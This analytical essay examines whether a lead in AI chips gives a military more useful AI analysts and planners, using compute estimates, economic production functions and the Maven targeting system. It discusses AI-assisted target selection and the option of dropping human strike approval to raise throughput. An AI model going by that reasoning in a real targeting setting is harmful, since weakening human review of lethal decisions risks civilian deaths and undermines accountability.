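# How sensors, weapons and doctrine limit the military value of more AI workers

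## The claim that more chips mean more military labour

AI labour is work that copies of AI models do in place of human analysts, planners or operators. These copies run on specialised chips in data centres. American firms design the best of these chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the restrictions are meant to hinder China's ability to "develop or run AI models at scale".

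Debate over the controls long centred on whether China could train a model as good as the American ones. A newer argument is that a country with more chips can run more copies of a model at once, which gives it more AI workers, some of which can serve in a military headquarters. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* defends the restrictions partly by arguing that AI chips help China's armed forces speed up targeting and combine battlefield information. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models, likewise includes "national security spheres" among the areas where a country needs chips to use its models.

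How much military power extra AI workers add depends on satellites, missiles, drones, and units that know how to use them. Chips do not supply any of these, and all of them grow slowly.

### From AI employees to AI analysts

The best-known version of the argument comes from Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary that the newsletter ChinaTalk first published on 29 April 2025. Chinese models were catching up with American ones despite the controls, and Heim argued that this was possible because one good model takes only a fraction of a country's chips. He compared chips to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make very many.

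On this view, the shortage hurts most once the model exists and the country wants to run it everywhere. Heim asked readers to picture AI systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues they never meet in person. The number an economy can deploy depends directly on its computing power, or compute. He concluded that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could field proportionally more of them.

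Heim was talking about the economy. His examples are drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research, and he comes closest to discussing war when he says that productivity growth strengthens "the underlying factors of national power". In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, says that general-purpose technologies such as electricity add to national power both directly, through the new things they make possible, and indirectly, through economic returns that a state can spend on its military. Heim's argument supports the indirect route, which does build military strength, but slowly, because the state still has to turn money into ships and missiles.

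In Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world’s militaries*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan makes the claim directly, writing that the number of AI analysts a military can have "will be directly proportional to the amount of compute it can get". He adds that whoever makes the most of cheap AI "will have a decisive advantage". He opens with an imagined scene in which an AI at the Pentagon proposes a strike on a radar site near Kaliningrad, a brigadier approves it with a click within four seconds, and a hypersonic missile follows. In this scene, about $1,000 of computing has replaced analysis that used to cost millions in human hours.

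Krishnan also gives figures from trials and exercises. In NATO acceptance trials, Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, went from sensor to shooter in about a dozen seconds. In the US Army's 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, operators approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds. The defence firm Anduril aims for about 90 seconds from detection to strike with its Lattice software. These short times mostly reflect fast decisions, because in an exercise the sensors are already watching and the weapons are already in range. The Kaliningrad scene has a similar gap, since it includes the price of the analysis but not the price of the missile.

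Other writers make claims at least as strong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes capable AI agents as "turning capital into labor", so that a country's power comes to depend on the quality of its models and the number of chips it has to run them. *Agentic Warfare*, by Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, argues that military advantage depends on people and machines making decisions faster together, and that better jets, missiles and drone swarms are not enough to secure it.

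The strongest version of the claim goes roughly as follows. Most staff work in a headquarters consists of reading, comparing, drafting and choosing, and AI models can do a large and growing part of it. If the two sides have models of similar quality, the advantage goes to the side that can run more copies, which is the side with more chips. A human analyst takes years to train and has to sleep, while a new copy of a model starts within moments and works around the clock. A side with many times more chips can therefore watch more places, test more plans and give its orders sooner, and an enemy who is a few minutes late in every engagement will lose many of them.

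### Why chips limit the number of copies

Inference compute is the chips and power that a country or company uses to run trained models. It limits how many copies of a model can work at once because of how models produce text.

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes its input, such as a question and a stack of documents, and stores a set of working notes. Then it writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the notes and the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) from memory. One fetch of the weights can serve hundreds of copies at once, so operators run copies in batches, but each copy has to process its own input and keep its own notes.

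The research group Epoch AI put numbers on this in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Its example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Suppose B copies each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000. Under ideal conditions the rack finishes the batch, in milliseconds, in

time = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B).

The first expression is the time it takes to do the arithmetic. The second is the time it takes to move data, which is 869 milliseconds, almost all of it for the weights, plus half a millisecond for each copy's notes. Below about 870 copies, moving data takes longer, and an extra copy raises the rack's total output. Above 870, the arithmetic takes longer, total output stops rising, and each new copy slows the others. If each copy must read 25,000 tokens, the crossover drops to 130 copies. So a worker who has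 to keep a long file in view uses far more of the rack's capacity than one who answers short questions, and intelligence analysis tends to involve long files.

The required speed also affects how many AI workers a set of chips can run. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays the work of real coding agents on different machines and counts how many agents each machine can serve per megawatt of power. According to its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), each agent runs more slowly when more agents share a system, so the count depends on the speed the buyer demands. The test uses targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. A headquarters that wants answers in seconds would get fewer workers from the same chips than one that can wait until morning.

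Within those limits, Krishnan's proportion holds and twice as many racks can run twice as many copies, but the absolute numbers are large. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI computing power, could generate 500 million tokens a second on tasks with 128,000 tokens of input. At 35 tokens a second for each copy, the minimum speed in that estimate, they could run as many as 14 million copies at once. A country with a tenth of that capacity could still run more than a million. Civilian users compete for the same chips, and Epoch found demand growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, but a government at war could put its own needs first. A seven-to-one or ten-to-one lead in AI workers therefore matters for targeting only if the smaller side runs out of them.

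### How large the American lead is

Heim's "roughly 10 times" was a round figure. The chart with his commentary gives the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio closer to six to one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 large AI systems up to March 2025, points to a slightly smaller lead.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents an October 2026 analysis that uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where chips have gone since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns them.

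| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (RAND) | Early 2025 | 77% | 12% | About 6 to 1 |
| Performance of AI supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | To March 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Compute by owner (Epoch AI) | To end of 2025 | Over 70%, five largest cloud companies only | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 |
| Compute by destination (Epoch AI) | From 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 to 1 |

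The ownership figure makes China look weakest because it leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Adding them would raise the figure from 5% to perhaps 7 or 8%. Seven to one is a reasonable working figure for 2026.

The American lead in AI compute is also growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

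Somala's *Ban the H20* gives reasons to expect that a sevenfold lead in compute would produce a smaller lead in AI workers. A chip's memory often limits how fast it runs a model more than its arithmetic does, and memory has improved more slowly from one generation to the next, so a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70% of the performance of a new one. Somala also calculated that a thirtyfold advantage in model efficiency would more than cancel a fifteenfold disadvantage in hardware.

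Both points are weaker now. Efficient methods spread once a lab publishes them, and American data centres can run open Chinese models, as in Epoch's example. Newer chips have also increased their advantage in running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that world capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says this is mainly because one Nvidia GB300 can, by Epoch's model, serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200, the older chip that Washington agreed in December 2025 to let China buy. A test on a real model reached only about half of the GB300's predicted output, so the factor of eight is uncertain. Still, seven to one, if anything, understates the American lead in AI workers.

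Counting AI workers leaves out their quality. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares national AI power to air power, where a small fleet of fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones.

### Three jobs and one missile launcher

These workers would be analysts, planners and operators. An analyst interprets what sensors collect, for example by comparing this morning's radar image of a valley with yesterday's and marking any new vehicles. A planner matches goals to available resources, for example by assigning forty approved targets to tonight's aircraft, missiles and refuelling tankers. An operator controls equipment, such as a drone whose camera must stay on a moving truck. National Defense University's *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* covers the first two jobs, describing AI that fuses streams of data and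 weighs possible courses of action. Anthropic says that China's military is already buying commercial models for the third job, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

All three jobs belong to the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Mobile missile launchers are a good test because advocates of AI have high hopes for using it against them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI might one day pinpoint all of a rival's mobile nuclear launchers.

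Imagine a truck with a conventional ballistic missile on its back. It leaves a tunnel, parks in a clearing, fires and drives off.

Finding the truck takes sensor time. Militaries call this collection of information by satellites, drones, radars and listening devices ISR, short for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. While a satellite photographs one valley, it is not photographing the next. Somebody must then do the analysis needed to recognise the truck in the image and rule out a fuel tanker or an inflatable decoy. Because the truck will move, a drone or another satellite has to keep it in view, which takes more sensor time.

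A planner then proposes a weapon, and an officer with the authority to strike decides whether to use it, weighing the risks of harming nearby civilians and of escalation. The strike needs a platform (a vehicle that carries sensors or weapons, such as an aircraft, ship, launcher or drone) already within range. It uses up a munition, which somebody has to replace. Checking the damage takes more sensor time and analysis, and if the munition missed, the force needs another one.

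AI labour supplies the analysis and much of the preparation for the decision. It can also suggest where to point the sensors, but it does not supply the satellite, the aircraft or the missile.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the launcher stands in the open for 30 minutes and a sensor detects it after 5. Human staff need 15 minutes to identify it and approve a strike, and AI labour cuts this to half a minute. The missile flies at 900 kilometres an hour. The strike succeeds if detection, decision and flight together take less than 30 minutes.

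| Distance to the nearest armed platform | Flight time | Total with human staff | Total with AI labour | Does AI labour change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 7 min | 27 min | 12 min | No, both hit |
| 200 km | 13 min | 33 min | 19 min | Yes, only AI labour hits |
| 500 km | 33 min | 53 min | 39 min | No, both miss |

The saving is fourteen and a half minutes in every row, but it changes the outcome in only one. It does not help if no sensor passes over the valley while the truck is outside, or if the force has run out of missiles. But a force with drones overhead, missiles to spare and an overworked staff could gain a great deal.

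British air defence in the Second World War owed much to radar, but an NDU Press article (2026) gives equal weight to the algorithms used with it. A 2026 RAND report, whose abstract appears in MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, says researchers are still in the early stages of understanding how AI will change warfighting. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable*, the same report considers what happens when human brainpower no longer limits armies, and finds that a swarm of 950 cheap drones beats a force of individually better ones. If that is right, the number of machines will matter more as AI makes brainpower abundant.

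The ratio of chips alone does not determine the military value of more AI workers. That value also depends on which step of the chain (sensor time, analysis, decision, platform or munition) is scarce for a given force against a given enemy.

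## How one scarce input limits the value of the others

Suppose that every strike uses up the same bundle of inputs: one target that a sensor has observed, one clearance by an analyst, one delivery by an aircraft or launcher, and one munition. If no input can stand in for another, the inputs work in fixed proportions, and the scarcest one sets the total:

strikes per day = the smallest of (targets observed, targets analysed, deliveries possible, munitions available).

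A hypothetical force has sensors that can observe 1,200 targets a day. Each analyst can clear 10 of them. Its aircraft and launchers can make 500 deliveries, and it has 400 munitions for the day.

| Analysts | Targets they can clear | Strikes | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 200 | Analysts |
| 40 | 400 | 400 | Analysts and munitions |
| 400 | 4,000 | 400 | Munitions |

Increasing the number of analysts from 20 to 40 doubles the number of strikes, but increasing it further to 400 adds none, even though 400 analysts could clear more than three times as many targets as the sensors observe.

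The extra analysts change the value of the other inputs. With 20 analysts, another 100 missiles would go unused. With 400 analysts, the same 100 missiles would produce 100 more strikes, after which deliveries would become the bottleneck, the input that limits the output of the whole chain. Missiles are therefore a complement of analysis, meaning that they become more valuable as analysis becomes plentiful, so a general who receives a thousand AI analysts will probably ask for more missiles.

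Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses similar reasoning to support a cautious view of AI and economic growth, and calls the slow steps weak links. For example, computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the slow steps.

### When inputs can partly replace one another

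A real headquarters has more room to substitute one input for another than fixed proportions allow. More planners can find routes that let each aircraft fly an extra mission, and closer analysis may show that one bomb will do where the old plan used two. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. When it is zero, the rule of the smallest input holds exactly. As it rises, extra labour can make up for more of a missile shortage.

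Economists often use a production function in which this elasticity is constant:

Y = A × [w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is output, meaning the strikes a force carries out or their military value. L is labour, human and AI together, and K is everything else: sensors, platforms and munitions. L and K both equal 1 at the starting point. Labour's weight, w, is between 0 and 1, and 1% more labour at that point raises output by w%. A is a scale factor, which can be set to 1. The elasticity is σ (sigma), and ρ (rho) is a convenient way of writing it. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = A × L^w × K^(1−w).

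In the next case, the force has ten times the labour, in line with Heim's tenfold American lead in compute, with equal weights and K unchanged. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or 1.82. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 10, or 3.16.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
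| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and missiles, adding labour can at most double output, because the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving 1 / 0.5. The first tenfold increase in labour produces most of the possible gain, and the next adds about 9% to output. Even if labour could replace missiles perfectly, ten times the labour would raise output to only 5.5 times its starting level, since labour accounted for half of output at the start.

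These results are sensitive to labour's weight. If it is 0.2, as it might be in a force with plenty of staff and few missiles, ten times the labour at an elasticity of 0.5 gives 1.22 times the output. If it is 0.8, the same increase gives 3.57 times the output. An overworked targeting cell (the staff who turn sensor reports into approved targets) could therefore gain a lot from AI labour even where inputs are poor substitutes for one another.

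The formula also shows how much more valuable missiles become. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, a small addition to K is worth 3.3 times as much after the tenfold increase in labour as before it. Doubling K at that point would raise output from 1.82 to 3.33.

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies this kind of function to the whole economy. It separates physical production from "intelligence" production, meaning work that people or machines can do without being present. In making cars, for example, smarter controllers can raise throughput and cut scrap, but the mechanics of the process limit the gain. If the two kinds of production complement each other, the returns to more AI flatten however fast AI grows, but if they substitute for each other, output can keep growing even though physical production stands still. Much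 of the disagreement between economists and AI experts, like much of the disagreement over AI labour in war, therefore depends on how easily one kind of production can substitute for the other.

One objection is that the elasticity need not stay fixed. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks that production needs. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly on the grounds that AI will be general enough to automate more of the work sooner. The military version of the objection would be that a large and clever staff finds a way to win with fewer missiles, perhaps by jamming a radar that the old plan would have bombed. That is a fair point about a war several years away, but it has less force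 for a war that starts tomorrow, because the staff would have only the jammers already built. The elasticity for a single day is probably close to zero, and it rises as a force gets time to buy different equipment and retrain.

### Better targets for the same missiles

Even with munitions fixed, extra analysis can improve the choice of what to hit. Counting strikes misses this gain.

Suppose a force has 100 missiles, and the values of possible targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If analysts have cleared only 100 targets, the force hits all of them, whatever their value, but if they have cleared more, it can hit the most valuable 100. With n cleared targets, the average value of the best 100 is (2n − 99) / (2n + 2).

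| Candidates | Average value struck | Total value of 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 99.5 |

The first tenfold increase in analysis nearly doubles the value of the same missiles. The next tenfold increase adds less than 5%, because no target is worth more than 1 and the force is already hitting targets worth nearly that much. The production function gave almost the same pattern at an elasticity of 0.5, where ten times the labour multiplied output by 1.9 and more labour could never more than double it.

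A few very valuable targets would change this. Suppose most targets are worth between 1 and 2, but one in a hundred is worth more than 10 and one in ten thousand more than 100. (The chance that a target is worth more than x is 1/x².) The average value of the targets struck is then about 2 when they are chosen from 100 candidates, 6.3 from 1,000 and 20 from 10,000. Each tenfold increase in candidates multiplies the average by about 3.16, with no ceiling, just as at an elasticity of 1. The average keeps rising because a longer list may still contain a target far more valuable than any found so far.

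How well analysis can substitute for missiles therefore depends partly on how much the targets differ in value. Careful target selection helps little against a thousand similar trucks, but a great deal against an air-defence network that relies on one command post. Jones's point about weak links helps explain why such targets exist. When a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can do great harm. An enemy's supply system or kill chain works this way, so one fuel depot or relay station may matter as much as a hundred vehicles.

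In the invented force with 400 munitions, analysts beyond the first 40 added no strikes, but they can raise the value of the targets struck. With 120 analysts, the force could clear all 1,200 targets that the sensors observe and pick the best 400. If target values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a struck target rises from 0.50 to 0.83, a gain of two-thirds from the same number of munitions. A 121st analyst adds nothing, because the sensors observe no more targets.

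Several things shrink the gain in practice. An enemy who knows which sites matter most will bury them, move them or surround them with decoys. The best targets also run out. If the whole list holds 10,000 targets and the force strikes 100 a day, then after 100 days it has struck everything on the list in any order, and good ranking has only brought the valuable strikes forward. That can still decide a short war. (How strikes add up to a won battle is a further question, which models such as the Lanchester equations address.)

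The example also assumes that somebody knows what each target is worth. If the ranking is pure guesswork, the average value of the targets struck stays at 0.50 however long the list is. Recognising a bridge in an image is a different kind of work from deciding how much its destruction would help, and the best-known theory of AI in war is based on that difference.

### Cheap prediction, costly judgment

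In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Data are observations of the world. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Judgment determines what is valuable, such as whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to the houses beside it. Action carries out the choice. Soldiers know much the same cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

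Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that as AI makes prediction easier, armies will want more of its complements, data and judgment, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. But data and judgment may not be as good in war as they are in commercial uses of AI. They conclude that AI will make people more important in war.

The 2020 paper sorts military work by these two complements.

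| Data | Judgment | What to expect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Easy to define in advance | Machines take over | Logistics and administration |
| Plentiful | Difficult | People and machines work together | Intelligence and planning |
| Sparse | Easy to define in advance | Automation is possible but risky | Targeting errors |
| Sparse | Difficult | People do better | Strategy and command |

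*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that armies are more likely to use AI in settings with settled procedures, and that those that adopt it are likely to add more procedures to make it work. In remarks reprinted by the security website OODA Loop, Lindsay says that excitement centres on killer robots but that "personnel systems, administration, logistics, and repairs" deserve more attention. This work matters because a better repair schedule puts more aircraft in the air and so raises the number of deliveries.

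An enemy makes both of AI's complements, data and judgment, scarcer. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem by inventing tactics that are hard to detect, feeding false data to the system or putting forces where a strike would cause a scandal. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, describes the same difficulty in banking. A bank trains a fraud detector on past applications, but fraudsters learn what triggers it and change their next applications, and no data exist yet on how people will behave after they adapt.

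*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) provides the formal model behind the theory. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is known, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Prediction reveals the state, and judgment is the slow work of finding out what the risky action would be worth in that state.

An invented example shows how prediction and judgment interact. A radar finds a vehicle that is equally likely to be either of two types. Holding fire is worth 8. A strike is worth 10 if it serves the commander's aims and 0 if it does not. A strike on either type has an 80% chance of serving those aims, but the commander has to think a type through to learn whether striking it would, and the delay reduces the payoff. An AI system that identifies the vehicle spares the commander from thinking about the wrong type.

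| Payoff left after thinking through one type | Best result without identification | Best result with identification | Value of identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 8.00 | 8.64 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 9.28 | 9.60 | 0.32 |

When judgment is slow, the commander holds fire either way, so identification is worthless. Somewhat faster judgment makes it valuable. When judgment takes no time or effort, the commander can think through both types beforehand, and the value of identification falls by half. Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that prediction and judgment are complements up to a threshold in the quality of judgment and substitutes above it. The bread-and-butter comparison therefore holds only below that threshold. It fits a headquarters where lawyers and commanders are struggling to keep up, but less well if judgment also becomes fast and easy.

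Prediction can also be the scarce part of a job. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, cite a study of call centres by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI tools raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. Good agents differed from weak ones mainly in predicting the best answer, and AI could predict it as well as the good agents could. Prediction is similarly scarce in an intelligence unit that has thousands of unread images and clear instructions about what to look for.

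### How much of the judgment AI can now supply

The strongest objection to this theory is that an AI may be able to predict judgment itself. The 2018 model rests on the assumption that, outside simple closed settings, "there is no current way for an AI to impute a utility function", meaning to work out what people value. That was a reasonable assumption about the image classifiers of the time. A current language model can read a commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and a record of past decisions, and apply them to a case that none of them mentions.

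Goldfarb accepts part of the reply. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, he says that he did not foresee how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgment. But he adds that there may never be enough data on some judgments, that people change their minds about what they want, and that nobody observes what would have happened after a different choice. All three problems are serious in war, because a state fights few large wars and its aims shift during each one.

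*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), a later paper by the same economists, narrows the claim. It separates "opportunity judgment", the ability to notice that something is worth improving, from "payoff judgment", the ability to know which action suits a given situation. Better cognitive tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable, but whether they do the same for payoff judgment depends on how much effort people withdraw once they have the tool. In the paper's model, generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgment. So an officer who sees that the enemy depends on one railway junction becomes more valuable with a thousand AI planners to work out the consequences, while an officer who matches familiar targets to familiar weapons may not.

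Military systems are already moving in this direction. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", which can leave people more time for strategic choices. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that AI agents that fuse battlefield data make human judgment ineffectual in that part of the chain because they take initiative and interpret what they find, the same features that make them attractive. The paper's warning is about control, but it also implies that machines are already doing some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserved for people, whether or not they do it well. Armies may accept this even where they should not. In another paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input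 would improve them.

The models of 2025 and 2026 therefore weaken the judgment half of the theory a good deal for routine cases, where somebody has already set the aims and the work is applying them, but much less for choosing the aims. A model can estimate how many civilians a strike might kill and predict what a particular general would decide, but a government still has to choose how many deaths it will accept and answer for that choice.

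Human approval can also remain scarce because a government requires it. Suppose the invented force needs an officer to review every strike, each officer can properly review 50 a day, and six are on duty. The smallest input is now 300 approvals, below the 400 munitions. Unlike a missile shortage, this limit can end in an afternoon if the government changes the rule, though the force would then make more mistakes. In a desperate war, the government might well change it. AI labour would then raise output until the force reached its next limit of 400 munitions.

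Better models do little to weaken the theory's claims about data. A model may extract more from each image, but it still cannot find a launcher that no sensor observed. If AI makes both prediction and judgment abundant, data and action will remain the scarce parts of the decision.

### Measuring the elasticity for a real force

The elasticities of 0, 0.5 and 1 are examples. A real force could have any of them, and its elasticity could change from month to month. Kording and Marinescu set theirs equal to an estimate for labour and capital in manufacturing. Factories seldom operate under attack, so that figure is weak evidence about a headquarters. Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 paper gives no number. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that even for civilian work, economists lack good data on how strongly the tasks within a job complement one another, partly because their models led them to look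 for substitution.

An estimate for an armed force would require daily records from many units. These would have to cover hours of human and AI analysis, hours of sensor coverage, aircraft and launchers ready for use, munitions in stock, and the number of targets at each stage of the chain. They would also have to include some measure of what each strike achieved, because counting targets alone would miss the gain from better targets.

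With such records, an analyst could work out how much output rises with a little more labour, and with a little more of everything else. In the production function, the ratio of the first increase to the second depends on the amount of labour per unit of K. If labour per unit of K rises tenfold and the ratio falls to a tenth of what it was, the elasticity is 1. If the ratio falls to a hundredth, the elasticity is 0.5.

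The effect of extra analysts is hard to measure because commanders send their best analysts and most of their missiles to the sector where the battle is heaviest. Labour, munitions and strikes therefore rise together, and a simple comparison would attribute some of the missiles' effect to the analysts. Giving new software to similar units in random order would come closer to an experiment, as would an exercise that varied the number of AI analysts and the stock of missiles separately. Approval times from exercises such as Scarlet Dragon cannot replace such a test, because they do not show how many more targets a force would destroy with its real stock of weapons.

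A commander can identify the scarce input with much less data by looking at where work piles up. Unread images suggest that analysis is scarce. Cleared targets that wait for an aircraft suggest a shortage of platforms, and aircraft that wait for bombs suggest a shortage of munitions. If analysts sit idle because no new images arrive, the force needs more sensors. The queues do not measure the elasticity, but they show whether another thousand AI analysts would have work to do.

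## When analysts were the shortage: the Maven targeting system

For most of its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the American military had too few trained analysts to keep up with the video its drones filmed around the clock. Some of the footage went entirely unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Even when people watched the footage, they caught only part of what it showed. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

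Satellites added to the imagery waiting for review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. Analysis was plainly the scarce input, although the estimate is a better guide to the volume of imagery than to the amount of useful intelligence in it, because much of the imagery presumably shows sea, desert and fields that nobody needs to study.

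Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven from 2017 to 2021, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Some of the data came as printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor's figure is a round one, and he spent years arguing for new software. If it is roughly right, an AI that did the analysis instantly would have saved at most 3% of the staff's time, while software that put all the data on one screen, with no AI in it, could have given them up to 33 times as many hours for analysis. Some of what people credit to AI in Maven is probably the work of ordinary software that brings data together, which needs few chips.

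### From Somalia to a shared map

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, recounts that special operators in the first trial, in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software analysed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and that it marked everything. Later, during a live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

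Improving Maven took a lot of human labour. Training one algorithm could require 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the software was not ready for snow or tanks, and the American team supporting Ukraine had companies retrain it overnight.

Google, the early partner, let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. Palantir built Maven Smart System, the platform American forces now use. The system would handle the missile truck from the earlier example roughly as follows.

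1. Sensor feeds arrive on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources in the system in 2024.
2. A computer-vision model finds the truck in an image and draws a yellow box around it.
3. An analyst checks the label and accepts or rejects it.
4. An operator selects the truck as a target, and the software ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.
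5. The request goes up the chain of command. Once an officer approves it, the operator sends the order to the firing unit from the same screen.
6. Sensors film the result, and analysts record the damage.

The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

Language models came later. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, dates the addition of Anthropic's Claude to late 2024. In 2026 the Pentagon moved to replace Claude after a dispute over permitted uses. Staff can now question the system in ordinary language, and have it draft courses of action or look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also ask for a ranked list of targets, for example radar stations by importance, and get a new list within minutes once damage reports come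 in. Another tool helps staff apply the rules on what the United States may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

So computer vision does part of the analyst's job and language models do part of the planner's. Manson says the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. That fits Manson's account only if "suggested" means sorted and ranked targets that people or other software had already found.

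### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence that Maven saves labour comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The series began as a tabletop exercise in 2020 and now takes place three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War. Units practise the whole targeting sequence, from finding possible targets to firing live rounds.

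*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps used Maven to match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell handled targets that had to be struck quickly, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20 people, making each of them about a hundred times as productive.

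The comparison has become standard. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of Maven, said in a 2025 speech that the 20 people could "match and even exceed" the old cell. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity and quotes Probasco as its source. All three accounts probably rest on a single assessment, so they should not be counted as separate evidence.

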